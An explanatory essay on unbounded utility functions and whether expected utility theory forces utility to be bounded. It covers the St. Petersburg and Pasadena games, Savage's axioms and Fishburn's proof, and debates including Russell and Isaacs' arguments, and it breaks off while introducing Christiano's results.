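# Unbounded utility functions and the coherence of expected utility maximization

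## What is an unbounded utility function, and what goes wrong with it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks uncertain options by their expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. A bounded utility function has values that all lie between two finite numbers. An unbounded one also gives every outcome a finite value, but the values can be arbitrarily high, arbitrarily low, or both.

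Anyone who thinks that each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before, and that there is no largest possible population, already has an unbounded utility function. But when utilities have no limit, some options have no expected utility for the theory to rank them by, and several theorems show that this gap leads to conflicts with principles of rational choice that look hard to give up.

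### A scale built from choices

Utility in this theory is a scale that theorists construct from an agent's choices between gambles, not a measure of money or pleasure. A gamble is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking does not determine how far apart the three holidays are on the scale. To find out, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust p until the two seem equally good. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for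 Cardiff would do just as well.

On this reading, described in Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023), utility is unbounded if, for every probability, however small, some outcome is good enough that this chance of it outweighs one unit of utility for certain. The unit can be anything. Goodsell's example sets it at the difference between humanity flourishing and an asteroid killing everyone, and it is then far from obvious that any outcome is good enough for a tiny chance of it to outweigh one unit. An unlimited supply of dollars would not show that utility is unbounded, since extra dollars may add less and less utility.

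John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility. Their axioms concern mixtures of gambles. A mixture is a gamble whose prizes are other gambles, treated as a single gamble with the overall probability of each outcome.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
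- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms allow unbounded utility as long as each gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. Textbooks often state the theorem for a finite set of outcomes, where utility is trivially bounded, but Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves it for any set of outcomes, restricting only the gambles. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* builds the same restriction into its definition, since it forms new gambles only from finite sets of old ones. For example, suppose an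 agent values dollars linearly and every whole number of dollars is a possible prize. Each gamble with finitely many prizes then has a finite expected utility. Comparing finite numbers is complete and transitive, and taking averages respects continuity and independence, so all four axioms hold even though the utility function has no upper bound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* argues instead that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do entail a bounded utility function, because a prize with infinite utility would violate continuity. Continuity requires some mixture of $1 and the prize to be exactly as good as a sure $2. But any mixture with a positive chance of the prize would be better than the $2, and one with no chance of it would be worse. This argument rules out a prize with infinite utility, but it doesn't show that utility is bounded. Utilities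 can rise without limit across a series of prizes while each prize's utility stays finite. Continuity then still holds, because for each of these prizes a small enough probability makes the mixture exactly as good as the $2.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

Problems start when a single gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, which has probability 1/2^n, the player receives 2^n dollars, so heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, and on the third $8. If the player values dollars linearly, each possible stopping point contributes 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility.

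If the house ends the game after n tosses and pays nothing when heads has not come up, the expected payoff is exactly $n, because each of the n possible winning tosses adds $1. With a limit of thirty tosses, the expected payoff is $30, although the top prize is over a billion dollars. Without a limit, the expected payoff is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which has no finite total.

Yet the player has a 3/4 chance of winning $4 or less and only 1 chance in 512 of winning more than $1,000, so few people would pay much for the ticket. The conclusion that it is worth more than any amount follows from dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one option to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. This argument doesn't require treating infinity as a number. The full gamble always pays at least as much as the version that stops after n tosses and sometimes pays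 more, so it must be worth more than $n, whatever n is. Russell and Isaacs (2020) use this reasoning in *Infinite Prospects* and argue further that no outcome of any kind could be the gamble's fair price.

Assigning the gamble an expected utility of "∞" shows that it is better than any finite sum, but little else. If we add one dollar to every prize, the new gamble is plainly better, as Goodsell points out, but its expected utility is also "∞".

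### Repairing the gamble, and breaking it again

The classic repair is to deny that money has linear utility. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a paper from 1738, supposes that a small gain in wealth adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Adding up such gains gives a logarithm. Take the utility of x dollars to be log₂ x, and let the player own nothing else. A prize of 2^n dollars then has utility n, and the expected utility is

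1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + ... = 2.

The sum of money with utility 2 is $4, so the ticket is worth $4. Bernoulli's prizes are half as large (one ducat, two, four, and so on), so he values the ticket at exactly two ducats for someone with no possessions. The value rises slowly with wealth, to about three ducats for someone who owns ten and about six for someone who owns a thousand.

But the logarithm has no upper limit, so larger prizes bring the paradox back. If the gamble pays 2^(2^n) dollars when heads first comes up on toss n, the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536, and on the fifth toss more than four billion dollars. The logarithm of the nth prize is 2^n, so each toss again contributes 1 to the expected utility, and the sum again has no finite total. We can build a similar gamble for any utility function without an upper bound by choosing, for each n, a prize with utility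 of at least 2^n and giving it probability 1/2^n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this way of restoring the paradox to a 1934 paper by the mathematician Karl Menger.

Peters (2011) argues in *Menger 1934 revisited* that mathematical errors in Menger's paper invalidate its case against Bernoulli's logarithm, but the divergent sum above does not depend on that paper. The logarithm does cap the price a player will pay, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the player will not risk ending up with nothing. But the player will pay any price below that cap, and so would hand over an entire fortune, of whatever size, for a ticket with an even chance of returning only $4.

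A bounded function blocks the recipe altogether. Let the utility of x dollars be 1 − 1/x, which rises with every extra dollar but never reaches 1. A prize of 2^n dollars has utility 1 − 1/2^n, and the expected utility of the original gamble is

1 − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The expected utility is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so the ticket is worth $3. With the enormous prizes that made the expected logarithmic utility infinite, it is worth about $7.09. The expected utility cannot exceed 1 for any schedule of prizes, because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Fishburn uses a function bounded in both directions, x/(|x| + 10,000) for a gain or loss of x dollars, and finds that a player with this function should decline to pay $100 for the ticket.

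Bounding utility also causes a problem. An agent whose utility for $x is 1 − 1/x prefers a sure $2 to a coin flip between $1 and any sum of money, however large. The $2 has utility 1/2, while the coin flip's expected utility is half of something less than 1. This agent is absurdly cautious, and a bounded function can approach its bound only at far better outcomes. But an agent with any bounded function will sometimes prefer a sure outcome to a coin flip between a worse outcome and any prize, however good.

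### Unbounded utilities, infinite outcomes, infinite expectations

Much confusion about the gamble comes from conflating different ideas. Utility is unbounded when, for each small probability, some outcome is good enough to make that chance of it worth taking, with better outcomes needed as the probability shrinks. An outcome of infinite utility would be a single outcome good enough for every probability, however small. Goodsell describes this as a difference in the order of the quantifiers. An infinitely good heaven would violate continuity, but an endless series of finite stays in heaven, each longer and better than the last, need not.

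A gamble can have infinite expected utility even if every prize in it is finite. In the St. Petersburg gamble, for example, the player is certain to win a finite amount (leaving aside the zero-probability case of a coin that never lands heads). So denying that anything is infinitely valuable doesn't resolve the paradox. An unbounded utility function leads to infinite expectations only if the agent faces gambles whose prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink.

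The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg gamble is a liar, since no bank is indefinitely large. Goodsell replies that the offer need not be reliable, because the expectation still diverges if the chance that the house pays falls towards zero slowly enough as the debt grows. Even if an agent thinks the offer has only a one in a billion chance of being genuine, each toss adds a billionth of a unit to the expectation instead of one unit, and infinitely many billionths have no finite sum. Jeffrey therefore needs an argument about which probabilities a reasonable agent could have, beyond the claim that the casino is lying.

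### When the order of the sum matters

When a gamble includes losses as well as gains, its expected utility can have no value at all, finite or infinite. Suppose the player loses 2 units of utility if heads first comes up on toss one, gains 4 if it first comes up on toss two, loses 8 if on toss three, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes contribute −1, +1, −1, +1, and so on, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever.

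A subtler case is the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. If heads first comes up on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses 2^n/n units when n is even. Taken in the order of the tosses, the contributions do settle down:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ... = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now take the same contributions in another order, one gain followed by two losses:

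(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + ... = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ...

Every term on the right is half of the corresponding term in the original series, so the total is half of ln 2, about 0.35. The new order still uses every contribution exactly once. Bernhard Riemann proved that other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity.

A gamble consists of outcomes and their probabilities, which have no built-in order for adding them up, so the order of the tosses is no more correct than any other. Nover and Hájek illustrate this with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the house writes each payoff on a card, drops the pile, and picks the cards up in a different order without changing the game.

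This can happen only when the gains and the losses each have an infinite sum. A utility function that is bounded below but not above allows the St. Petersburg gamble but not the Pasadena game. If utility is bounded both above and below, the sum is finite and the same in every order.

### From Bernoulli to bounded utility

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in a letter of 1713, originally with a die. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin and proposed treating every sum above 2^24 ducats, roughly 17 million, as worth no more than that, which lowers the value of the ticket to 13 ducats. Cramer's bounded utility came ten years before the better-known logarithmic solution, which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy. Daniel quoted Cramer's letter and noted that its theory was similar to his own. Menger (1979), in *The role of uncertainty in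 economics*, dates his essay on the subject to 1923, with a lecture in Vienna in 1927 and publication in 1934. By 1970 the economist Kenneth Arrow was recommending bounded utility functions to avoid the paradox.

Avoiding a paradox is a weak reason to adopt a view about what matters, but decision theorists have since found stronger reasons to accept bounded utility, including a proof from the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. Fishburn has a version for gambles with given probabilities. He keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, allows mixtures of infinitely many gambles, and adds a weak form of dominance: a gamble whose every prize is better than some outcome y is at least as good as y. The axioms then require the St. Petersburg gamble to have a real number as its utility. But its first n prizes contribute at least n, and dominance prevents the remaining prizes from cancelling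 that contribution, so the gamble's utility would have to be larger than every whole number. No real number is that large, so an agent who accepts all of these conditions must have a bounded utility function.

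## Do Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded?

Savage's axioms do force utility to be bounded, although Leonard Savage did not know this when he published them in 1954. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms take probabilities as given. Savage instead started from an agent's choices between options whose results depend on unknown facts, and derived from those choices both the probability the agent assigns to each event and the utility the agent assigns to each outcome. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, call this derivation "the crowning glory of decision theory", so a limit on utility that follows from it is hard to dismiss.

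### Probability and utility from preference

In Savage's framework, a state is one complete way the world might be, and exactly one state is true. An event is a set of states. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, is the act that gives "wet" in the states where it rains and "dry, with free hands" in the others. We can treat an outcome as the act that gives it in every state, so an agent who ranks acts also ranks outcomes. Any function from states to outcomes counts as an act, even if no one could perform it.

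Savage's first six axioms, as Abdellaoui and Wakker state them, amount to the following.

- P1: The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- P2: If two acts give the same outcomes on some event, their order does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- P3: Putting a better outcome in place of a worse one on an event improves an act, unless the agent treats the event as having no chance of happening.
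- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
- P5: Some outcome is better than some other.
- P6: If f is better than g, the states divide into finitely many events so improbable that changing either act to a given outcome on any one of them leaves f better.

Savage derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences between bets. She considers A more likely than B if she would rather bet on A than on B for the same prize, and P4 guarantees that the choice of prize makes no difference. P6 makes the states so finely divisible that any event can be split in any proportion, which allows these comparisons to be turned into numbers. An agent who satisfies P1–P6 ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, and these axioms allow her utility function to be unbounded.

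### What P7 adds

The seventh axiom extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes. It uses the idea of a preference "given B". To compare two acts given an event B, we change them so that they agree outside B and see which the agent then prefers. By P2, it doesn't matter how we make them agree. P7 then has two halves:

- If g is at least as good, given B, as each outcome f(s) that f gives in a state s in B, then g is at least as good as f given B.
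- If each outcome g(s) that g gives in a state s in B is at least as good as f given B, then g is at least as good as f given B.

If one act is at least as good as every outcome another act could lead to, then it is at least as good as that other act.

An example of Savage's, which Fishburn sets as an exercise in his 1970 book, shows that P1–P6 do not imply this, although it sounds almost too obvious to need an axiom. Let the outcomes be the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, each with utility equal to itself. The state is a positive integer, chosen so that each integer has probability zero while the even numbers together have probability 1/2. Standard probability theory forbids such a distribution, but Savage requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events (finite additivity).

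Suppose an agent scores each act by its expected utility plus a bonus equal to the probability that the outcome is arbitrarily close to 1. An act with finitely many outcomes never gets a bonus, and the agent's preferences satisfy P1–P6. An act that gives n/(n + 1) when the state n is even and 0 when it is odd has an expected utility of 1/2 and a bonus of 1/2, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.9. Expected utility therefore fails to describe her preferences, even though her utility function is bounded. She also violates P7. She prefers an act that gives n/(n + 1) in every state, which scores 2, to the first act, which scores 1, even though every outcome of the second act scores less than 1 and so is worse to her than the first act.

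Without P7, utility may be unbounded, but the remaining axioms don't guarantee that the agent ranks acts with infinitely many outcomes by their expected utility.

### The boundedness proof

Fishburn's proof supposes that utility has no upper limit and derives a contradiction.

1. Using P6, divide the states into events B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. As in the St. Petersburg gamble, let the act f give on each Bₙ an outcome xₙ with a utility of at least 2^n, taken here as exactly 2^n to keep the arithmetic simple.

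2. This act is better than every single outcome. Take an outcome with utility 30, and cap f at x₃₀, so that it gives x₃₀ wherever it would have given something better. The capped act has finitely many outcomes. Its expected utility is 31: one unit from each of the first thirty events, and one more from the remaining states, which have probability 1/2^30 and now yield 2^30. The capped act is therefore better than the outcome. The original f is at least as good as the capped act, because the two differ only where f gives something better than x₃₀, and P7 makes f at least as good as x₃₀ there. A higher cap deals with any better outcome in the same way.

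3. Let f′ be the same as f, except that on B₁ it gives x₂ instead of x₁. It yields 4 units where f yields 2, with probability 1/2. By the argument of step 2, f′ is also better than every single outcome.

4. Given B₁, f′ is strictly better than f, and elsewhere they are identical. The Sure Thing Principle, which follows from P1 and P2, tells us that an option at least as good given each event in a finite partition, and strictly better given one of them, is strictly better overall. So f′ is strictly better than f.

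5. But f is better than every outcome of f′, so by P7 it is at least as good as f′. The same reasoning with the acts exchanged makes f′ at least as good as f. They are therefore equally good, which contradicts step 4.

A mirror-image argument shows that utility is also bounded below. Weakening P7 slightly does not avoid these bounds. Wakker (1993) points out in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Fishburn's version of the axiom applies only when one act is strictly better or strictly worse than each outcome of the other, and that unbounded utility still leads to a contradiction.

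Wakker credits the discovery to Fishburn and Savage together. Fishburn published the proof in 1970, and Savage reported the result in a footnote to the 1972 second edition of his book. Savage had already proved the lemma behind step 5 in 1954, that two acts each at least as good as every outcome must be equally good, but he did not see that it ruled out unbounded utility. Arrow found in 1971 that a similar set of axioms has the same consequence.

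### Why the St. Petersburg act exists at all

P6 guarantees that the events in step 1 exist, and the assumption of unbounded utility guarantees that the outcomes do. Under Savage's definition, any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. The gamble is therefore an act, and P1 requires the agent to rank it against every other act, whether or not a casino could offer it.

An agent with unbounded utility who does rank all these acts must break one of the other axioms. Savage sent Fishburn an example in which only P2 fails. The agent ranks acts by the expected value of a payoff that is never negative, and treats all infinite expectations as equal. Suppose one act pays $1 on heads, another pays $2 on heads, and both give the St. Petersburg gamble on tails. Both expectations are infinite, so the agent is indifferent. If both acts instead pay $0 on tails, she prefers the second. This violates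 P2, which requires that her preference between two acts not depend on the outcomes they share.

A defender of unbounded utility might give up P7 instead. If every prize in the St. Petersburg gamble is reduced by one unit, the reduced gamble is still better than any single prize of the original. P7 then implies that the reduced gamble is at least as good as the original, even though the original pays more in every state. To the defender, this looks like a counterexample to P7. But it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts unbounded utility, and the defender must still explain how to rank acts with infinitely many outcomes.

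### Ranking fewer acts

The other option is to stop requiring the agent to rank everything. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) does this for gambles with given probabilities. Its axioms apply to any convex set of gambles, one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. They hold exactly when some utility function gives every gamble in the set a finite expected utility and ranks the gambles by it. That function may be unbounded even if some of the gambles have infinitely many outcomes. Mixing two gambles with finite expected utilities always produces a gamble with finite expected utility, whereas the infinite mixtures in Fishburn's earlier boundedness result can produce one with infinite expected utility.

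Toulet took a similar approach to Savage's own theory in 1986. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* relaxes the complete ordering of acts, which Toulet considers too strong an assumption. Wakker finds open problems in that paper, including how to define which acts the agent can compare, and offers a cleaner solution. His theorem covers any set of acts that includes all those with finitely many outcomes, provided that the agent's preferences over the set meet certain conditions. The main new one is truncation-continuity:

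- If f is better than some act h with finitely many outcomes, f stays better than h when we cap its best outcomes at some sufficiently high level.
- If f is worse than h, f stays worse when we raise its worst outcomes to some sufficiently low floor.

The agent in the earlier example, who gives a bonus for outcomes close to 1, breaks this rule. She prefers the act with a score of 1 to a sure 0.9, but capping the act at any outcome removes the bonus and reverses her preference.

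Wakker also requires each act in the set to be exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. The St. Petersburg act is better than every such act, so the set must exclude it. The set can include an act whose utilities are normally distributed, because its expected utility is finite even though its possible utilities are unbounded. Wakker keeps P1, P4 and P5 for the acts in the set, needs P2, P3 and P6 only for acts with finitely many outcomes, and replaces P7 with a variant that is equivalent to it in Savage's setting.

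Other writers had mostly attributed bounded utility to P6 and P7. Wakker attributes it to the requirement that the agent rank all acts completely, since P6 and P7 can both hold with unbounded utility when the agent has fewer acts to rank. Singling out that requirement as the cause seems to me too strong, because in Savage's example the ranking is still complete and P2 fails.

 

If an agent comes to believe that one of her options is an act the restriction excludes, she cannot use the theory to choose. The excluded acts also depend on the agent's probabilities and utilities, since the same act can have a finite expectation for one agent and an infinite one for another. Wakker leaves the ranking of acts with infinite expectations to future research, and knows of no sensible complete ordering of them.

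### Kennaway's limits and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, readmits some of these acts. It describes revised axioms that start from acts with finitely many outcomes and add others only as limits of these. Kennaway models this on integration, where mathematicians define the integral for simple functions, extend it by taking limits, and accept that some functions have no integral rather than conclude that the real numbers must be bounded. Every preference ordering that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, but his also allow unbounded utility.

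In this system the St. Petersburg act has infinite utility, while the version in which every second prize becomes a loss has no limiting utility and falls outside the theory. Kennaway accepts that P2 fails for infinite utilities. His agent is also indifferent between the St. Petersburg act and the same act with one unit added to every prize, so dominance fails too. He replies that intuitions about infinite cases are untrustworthy.

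Kennaway also complains that Savage's axioms exclude harmless acts. An act that yields n units of utility with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of 2, but such an act is impossible for an agent with bounded utility, because its outcomes need utilities that rise without limit. Kennaway reports in the comments on *Utility need not be bounded* that a couple of journals rejected his paper and that he later put a four-page version online.

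The theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoids the problem by limiting which gambles are available. Their agent ranks propositions about how the world might be, and the only gambles are those already in her picture of the world, so theorists cannot create new ones by matching outcomes to states at will. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the framework partly because it does not force an agent to consider things she takes to be impossible. As Kennaway explains, every proposition in the theory has a finite utility, but these utilities can be unbounded above and below. The theory excludes the St. Petersburg gamble but allows the harmless act with an expected utility of 2.

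This gives a defender of unbounded utility a consistent theory, but only for agents with certain beliefs. An agent who gives some credence to a St. Petersburg offer with no limit on the utility at stake does not satisfy the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms.

### Sniffnoy against Kennaway

Kennaway wrote his axioms after an argument with another LessWrong contributor, Sniffnoy, who holds that utility must be bounded because Savage's axioms are sound. Sniffnoy treats preferences as basic and a utility function as only a description of them, so on this view a moral theory that needs unbounded utility fails to describe any coherent set of preferences. Sniffnoy grants that value may grow steadily with the number of lives in familiar cases, but trusts simple coherence conditions much more than this pattern in unfamiliar ones.

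Kennaway argues that the axioms contain a flaw because their conclusion, that utility is bounded, seems wrong. He compares them to Euclid's axioms, which seemed obviously true of physical space until physicists found reasons to replace them. He also asks at what number of lives their value would start to level off, and how anyone could discover the limit. Sniffnoy answers that a bounded function need not have such a point, since it can keep rising towards its limit forever.

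Sniffnoy's best objection is to leaving some acts unranked. An agent who faces a choice has to do something, and if she picks arbitrarily, it is unclear how that differs from indifference. Another commenter suggested that such a choice need never arise. Suppose the agent's probabilities for very good and very bad outcomes fall much faster than the utilities grow, so that the expected absolute value of her utility is finite. Learning that an event of probability p has happened can multiply that expectation by at most 1/p, so it stays finite whatever she learns. Sniffnoy called this the most plausible way around the problem, but noted that it also requires limiting which acts exist, since Savage's definition allows the St. Petersburg act whatever the agent believes.

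A commenter on Kennaway's post raised the opposite worry, comparing the exclusion of troublesome gambles to escaping an impossibility theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble. Some people assign a small probability to facing such a gamble and have preferences about it. Kennaway replied that Savage's axioms exclude even more. That is true, and it shows that the boundedness theorem alone cannot settle the matter, but it gives those people no guidance on what to choose.

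### Dominance failures that bounded utility does not cure

Savage's unrestricted acts still cause difficulty when utility is bounded. Suppose again that the state is a positive integer and that each integer has probability zero. One act yields utility 0 in every state, and another yields 1/n in state n, so no utility exceeds 1. For any given positive amount, the second act yields more than that amount in only finitely many states, which together have probability zero, so its expected utility is also 0. An agent who maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two acts, even though the second is better in every state.

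Fishburn's 1970 book already includes an exercise to construct a case of this kind in which P1–P7 all hold. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traces such cases to Savage's combination of unrestricted acts and events with finitely additive probability. In a related LessWrong post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, the author suspects that the unrestricted domain is mostly responsible, but has not managed to separate its effect from that of axioms such as P2 and P4.

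The ICML paper lists several repairs: countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, or a restriction on the acts, outcomes or states. Supporters of bounded utility can adopt either of the first two and keep Fishburn's theorem. Restricting the acts is riskier for them, because the proof fails if the restriction excludes the St. Petersburg act.

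## Are unbounded preferences irrational?

A defender of unbounded utility can avoid the conclusion of Savage's theorem by rejecting P7, an axiom she may never have found obvious. But Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who values the St. Petersburg gamble as unbounded utility demands will sometimes end up worse off than she needed to be, and that this counts against her as much as it does against people who violate expected utility theory in ordinary finite cases.

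### A ticket with no fair price

Their example is Lin, who values money linearly and respects dominance. We already know that a St. Petersburg ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it is worth less to her than anything she might value above every finite sum, such as a priceless painting or true love. The ticket is certain to pay only a finite amount, so by dominance she should not trade such a thing for it. Anything she could trade for the ticket is therefore either too little, if it is no better than some finite sum, or too much, if it is better than all of them.

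Even new kinds of outcome could not include one worth exactly as much as Lin's ticket. By contrast, a bet that pays $1 if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and someone could mint a coin with that value, though none exists. The argument also applies to utilities drawn from number systems that contain infinite numbers, so no such system can give the ticket a utility that an outcome could also have. This is awkward for theorists, but Lin's preferences might still be rational.

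### Lin's wasted journey

Lin gets a St. Petersburg ticket, A. She then sees an advertisement from the owner of another, B, which depends on a different coin. The owner lives in Long Beach and will give B plus $100 for A. The round trip costs $50, so the trade would leave Lin with B and an extra $50. She prefers that to A, so she sets off.

On the doorstep she learns from her phone that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B pays $16. The swap would now bring her $116, but A's result is still unknown, and A is worth more to her than any finite sum. So she keeps A and goes home with $50 less than she would have had if she had stayed there.

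Lin would have turned back even if B had paid a million dollars, since B was certain to pay some finite sum. The two tickets also don't need to be equally good. If B plus $50 were no better to her than A, the story would work with the tickets exchanged.

Lin can lose money even when she foresees the trade. In a second version, the owner of B will visit Lin unless she pays $50 to prevent it. The owner will tell her what A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she will accept, because A will have turned out to be worth only a finite sum. The visit would therefore leave her with B minus $100, so she pays the $50. Yet she could have kept A without paying anything by allowing the visit and refusing the trade. She could also resolve in advance to ignore whatever she hears, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since decision theory would then guide only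 her choice of a plan.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Lin's preferences violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are partitioned into countably many events of positive probability, and one option is better than another given each event, then it must be better overall. This extends Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which covers finite partitions.

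If we divide the possibilities by the toss on which A's coin first lands heads, A is worth a known finite sum given any of these events, and Lin prefers B. The principle therefore implies that B is better than A. If we divide the possibilities by B's result instead, the principle implies that A is better than B. Finite partitions cause no such conflict, because any finite partition includes at least one event given which A's prize has no upper limit.

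Russell and Isaacs defend the principle by appealing to the usual arguments for Savage's finite version. Agents who violate that version choose dominated strategies when they gain information. They also sometimes pay to avoid information, whereas an expected utility maximizer never has a reason to refuse free information before a choice. Finally, agents who violate the finite version reject good advice. A friend who shared Lin's beliefs and values but had also seen B's result would tell her to keep A, whatever that result was, and she knows this before she sets off for Long Beach.

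None of these arguments depends on the number of possible answers to a question. Before looking out of a window, nobody has a finite list of everything that might be outside. Some philosophers reject the arguments because they think rationality governs each choice separately and two rational choices can add up to a loss. But rejecting the arguments also removes their support for the finite principle. Anyone who accepts expected utility theory because of these arguments needs a reason to think the arguments fail only in infinite cases.

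### McGee's Dutch book

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, offer such a reason. They are responding to the philosopher Vann McGee, who argued in 1999 that agents with unbounded utility are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that look favourable one by one but together guarantee a loss. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers the agent an endless series of bets, with these payoffs in units of utility:

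| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −46 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 1 also loses one unit if tails never comes up. Every bet has a positive expected value. Bet 2, for example, is worth −4 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/4 = 1/4. The total expected value of the first n bets rises toward 2 units as n grows. But an agent who accepts all of the bets is certain to lose 1 unit.

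Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to a story about Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She does better to take each piece, whatever else she takes, but taking them all is a disaster. They conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not always require the dominant choice. McGee's agent should choose between whole packages of bets. There is no best package, but many are better than taking every bet. If the bets arrive one at a time and she cannot bind herself to a plan, she may end up with the sure loss of 1 without making an irrational choice.

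Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, similarly argues in *Trust in Bayes* that the value of the infinite package is not the limit of the values of the finite ones, so the rational choice in the infinite case need not be the limit of the rational choices in the finite cases. In the comments, Neel Krishnaswami objects that this amounts to accepting Dutch books as rational. Yudkowsky answers that bounding utility would not prevent such traps. Someone whose utility can never exceed 1 might swap a utility of 0.50 today for 0.75 tomorrow, then swap that for 0.875 the day after, and so on, without ever collecting anything.

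These replies work against McGee's argument but not against Lin's story. McGee's agent has infinitely many packages to choose from, and Eve has infinitely many sets of pieces. Lin has only three strategies: stay at home, go and swap, or go and keep A. Staying at home dominates the strategy she ends up following, and no strategy dominates staying at home. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss two-round games closer to Lin's, and hold that a rational person who cannot control her later choices may lose such games. As Russell and Isaacs point out, that defence does not depend on infinity, and it undermines the finite principle as well.

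### Infinite value in order of priority

Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that every rational agent has a bounded utility function. Their Equivalence Theorem covers complete and transitive preferences over gambles with countably many outcomes. For such preferences, these four conditions are equivalent:

- Countable Independence: if every part of a mixture is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, the whole mixture is at least as good, and it is better if some part is better. The mixture can have infinitely many parts.
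- Extended outcomes: every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome, or as some outcome that we could consistently add.
- Limitedness: there is no infinite series of gambles each at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Ordinary Independence must also hold.
- Ranked utilities: each outcome's utility is a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1. The agent compares gambles by the expected value of the first number, uses the second to break ties, and so on down the sequence.

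The first condition is the Countable Sure Thing Principle adapted to gambles with given probabilities. A St. Petersburg gamble violates it. The gamble is a mixture of its prizes and, like any gamble, also a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the prize it replaces, so the principle implies that the gamble is better than itself. With unbounded real utilities, one can always construct such a gamble, so the theorem excludes them.

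But it allows some infinite utilities. Maggie, another of their characters, prefers any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park, and considers the park only when two gambles give the same chance of the aquarium. No real-valued utility function describes these preferences, yet they satisfy all four conditions. The conditions also allow an agent to give today's happiness priority over any amount of tomorrow's, tomorrow's over any amount of the next day's, and so on forever. They rule out the reverse preferences, with each day infinitely more important than the one before, because a gamble with some chance of each day's reward would then be better than every reward it could give.

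Russell and Isaacs find this structure surprising and don't try to make it intuitive. The result is odd for anyone who wants bounded utility in order to avoid chasing tiny chances of enormous rewards, because Maggie chases them without limit and the theorem doesn't rule out her preferences.

### Christiano's impossibility results

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano derived contradictions from assumptions about preferences, without assuming a utility function. His first result assumes that no gamble is better than itself, that improving every part of a mixture improves the whole, and that there is an endless series of outcomes each more than twice as good as the last. It does not require preferences to be complete or transitive.

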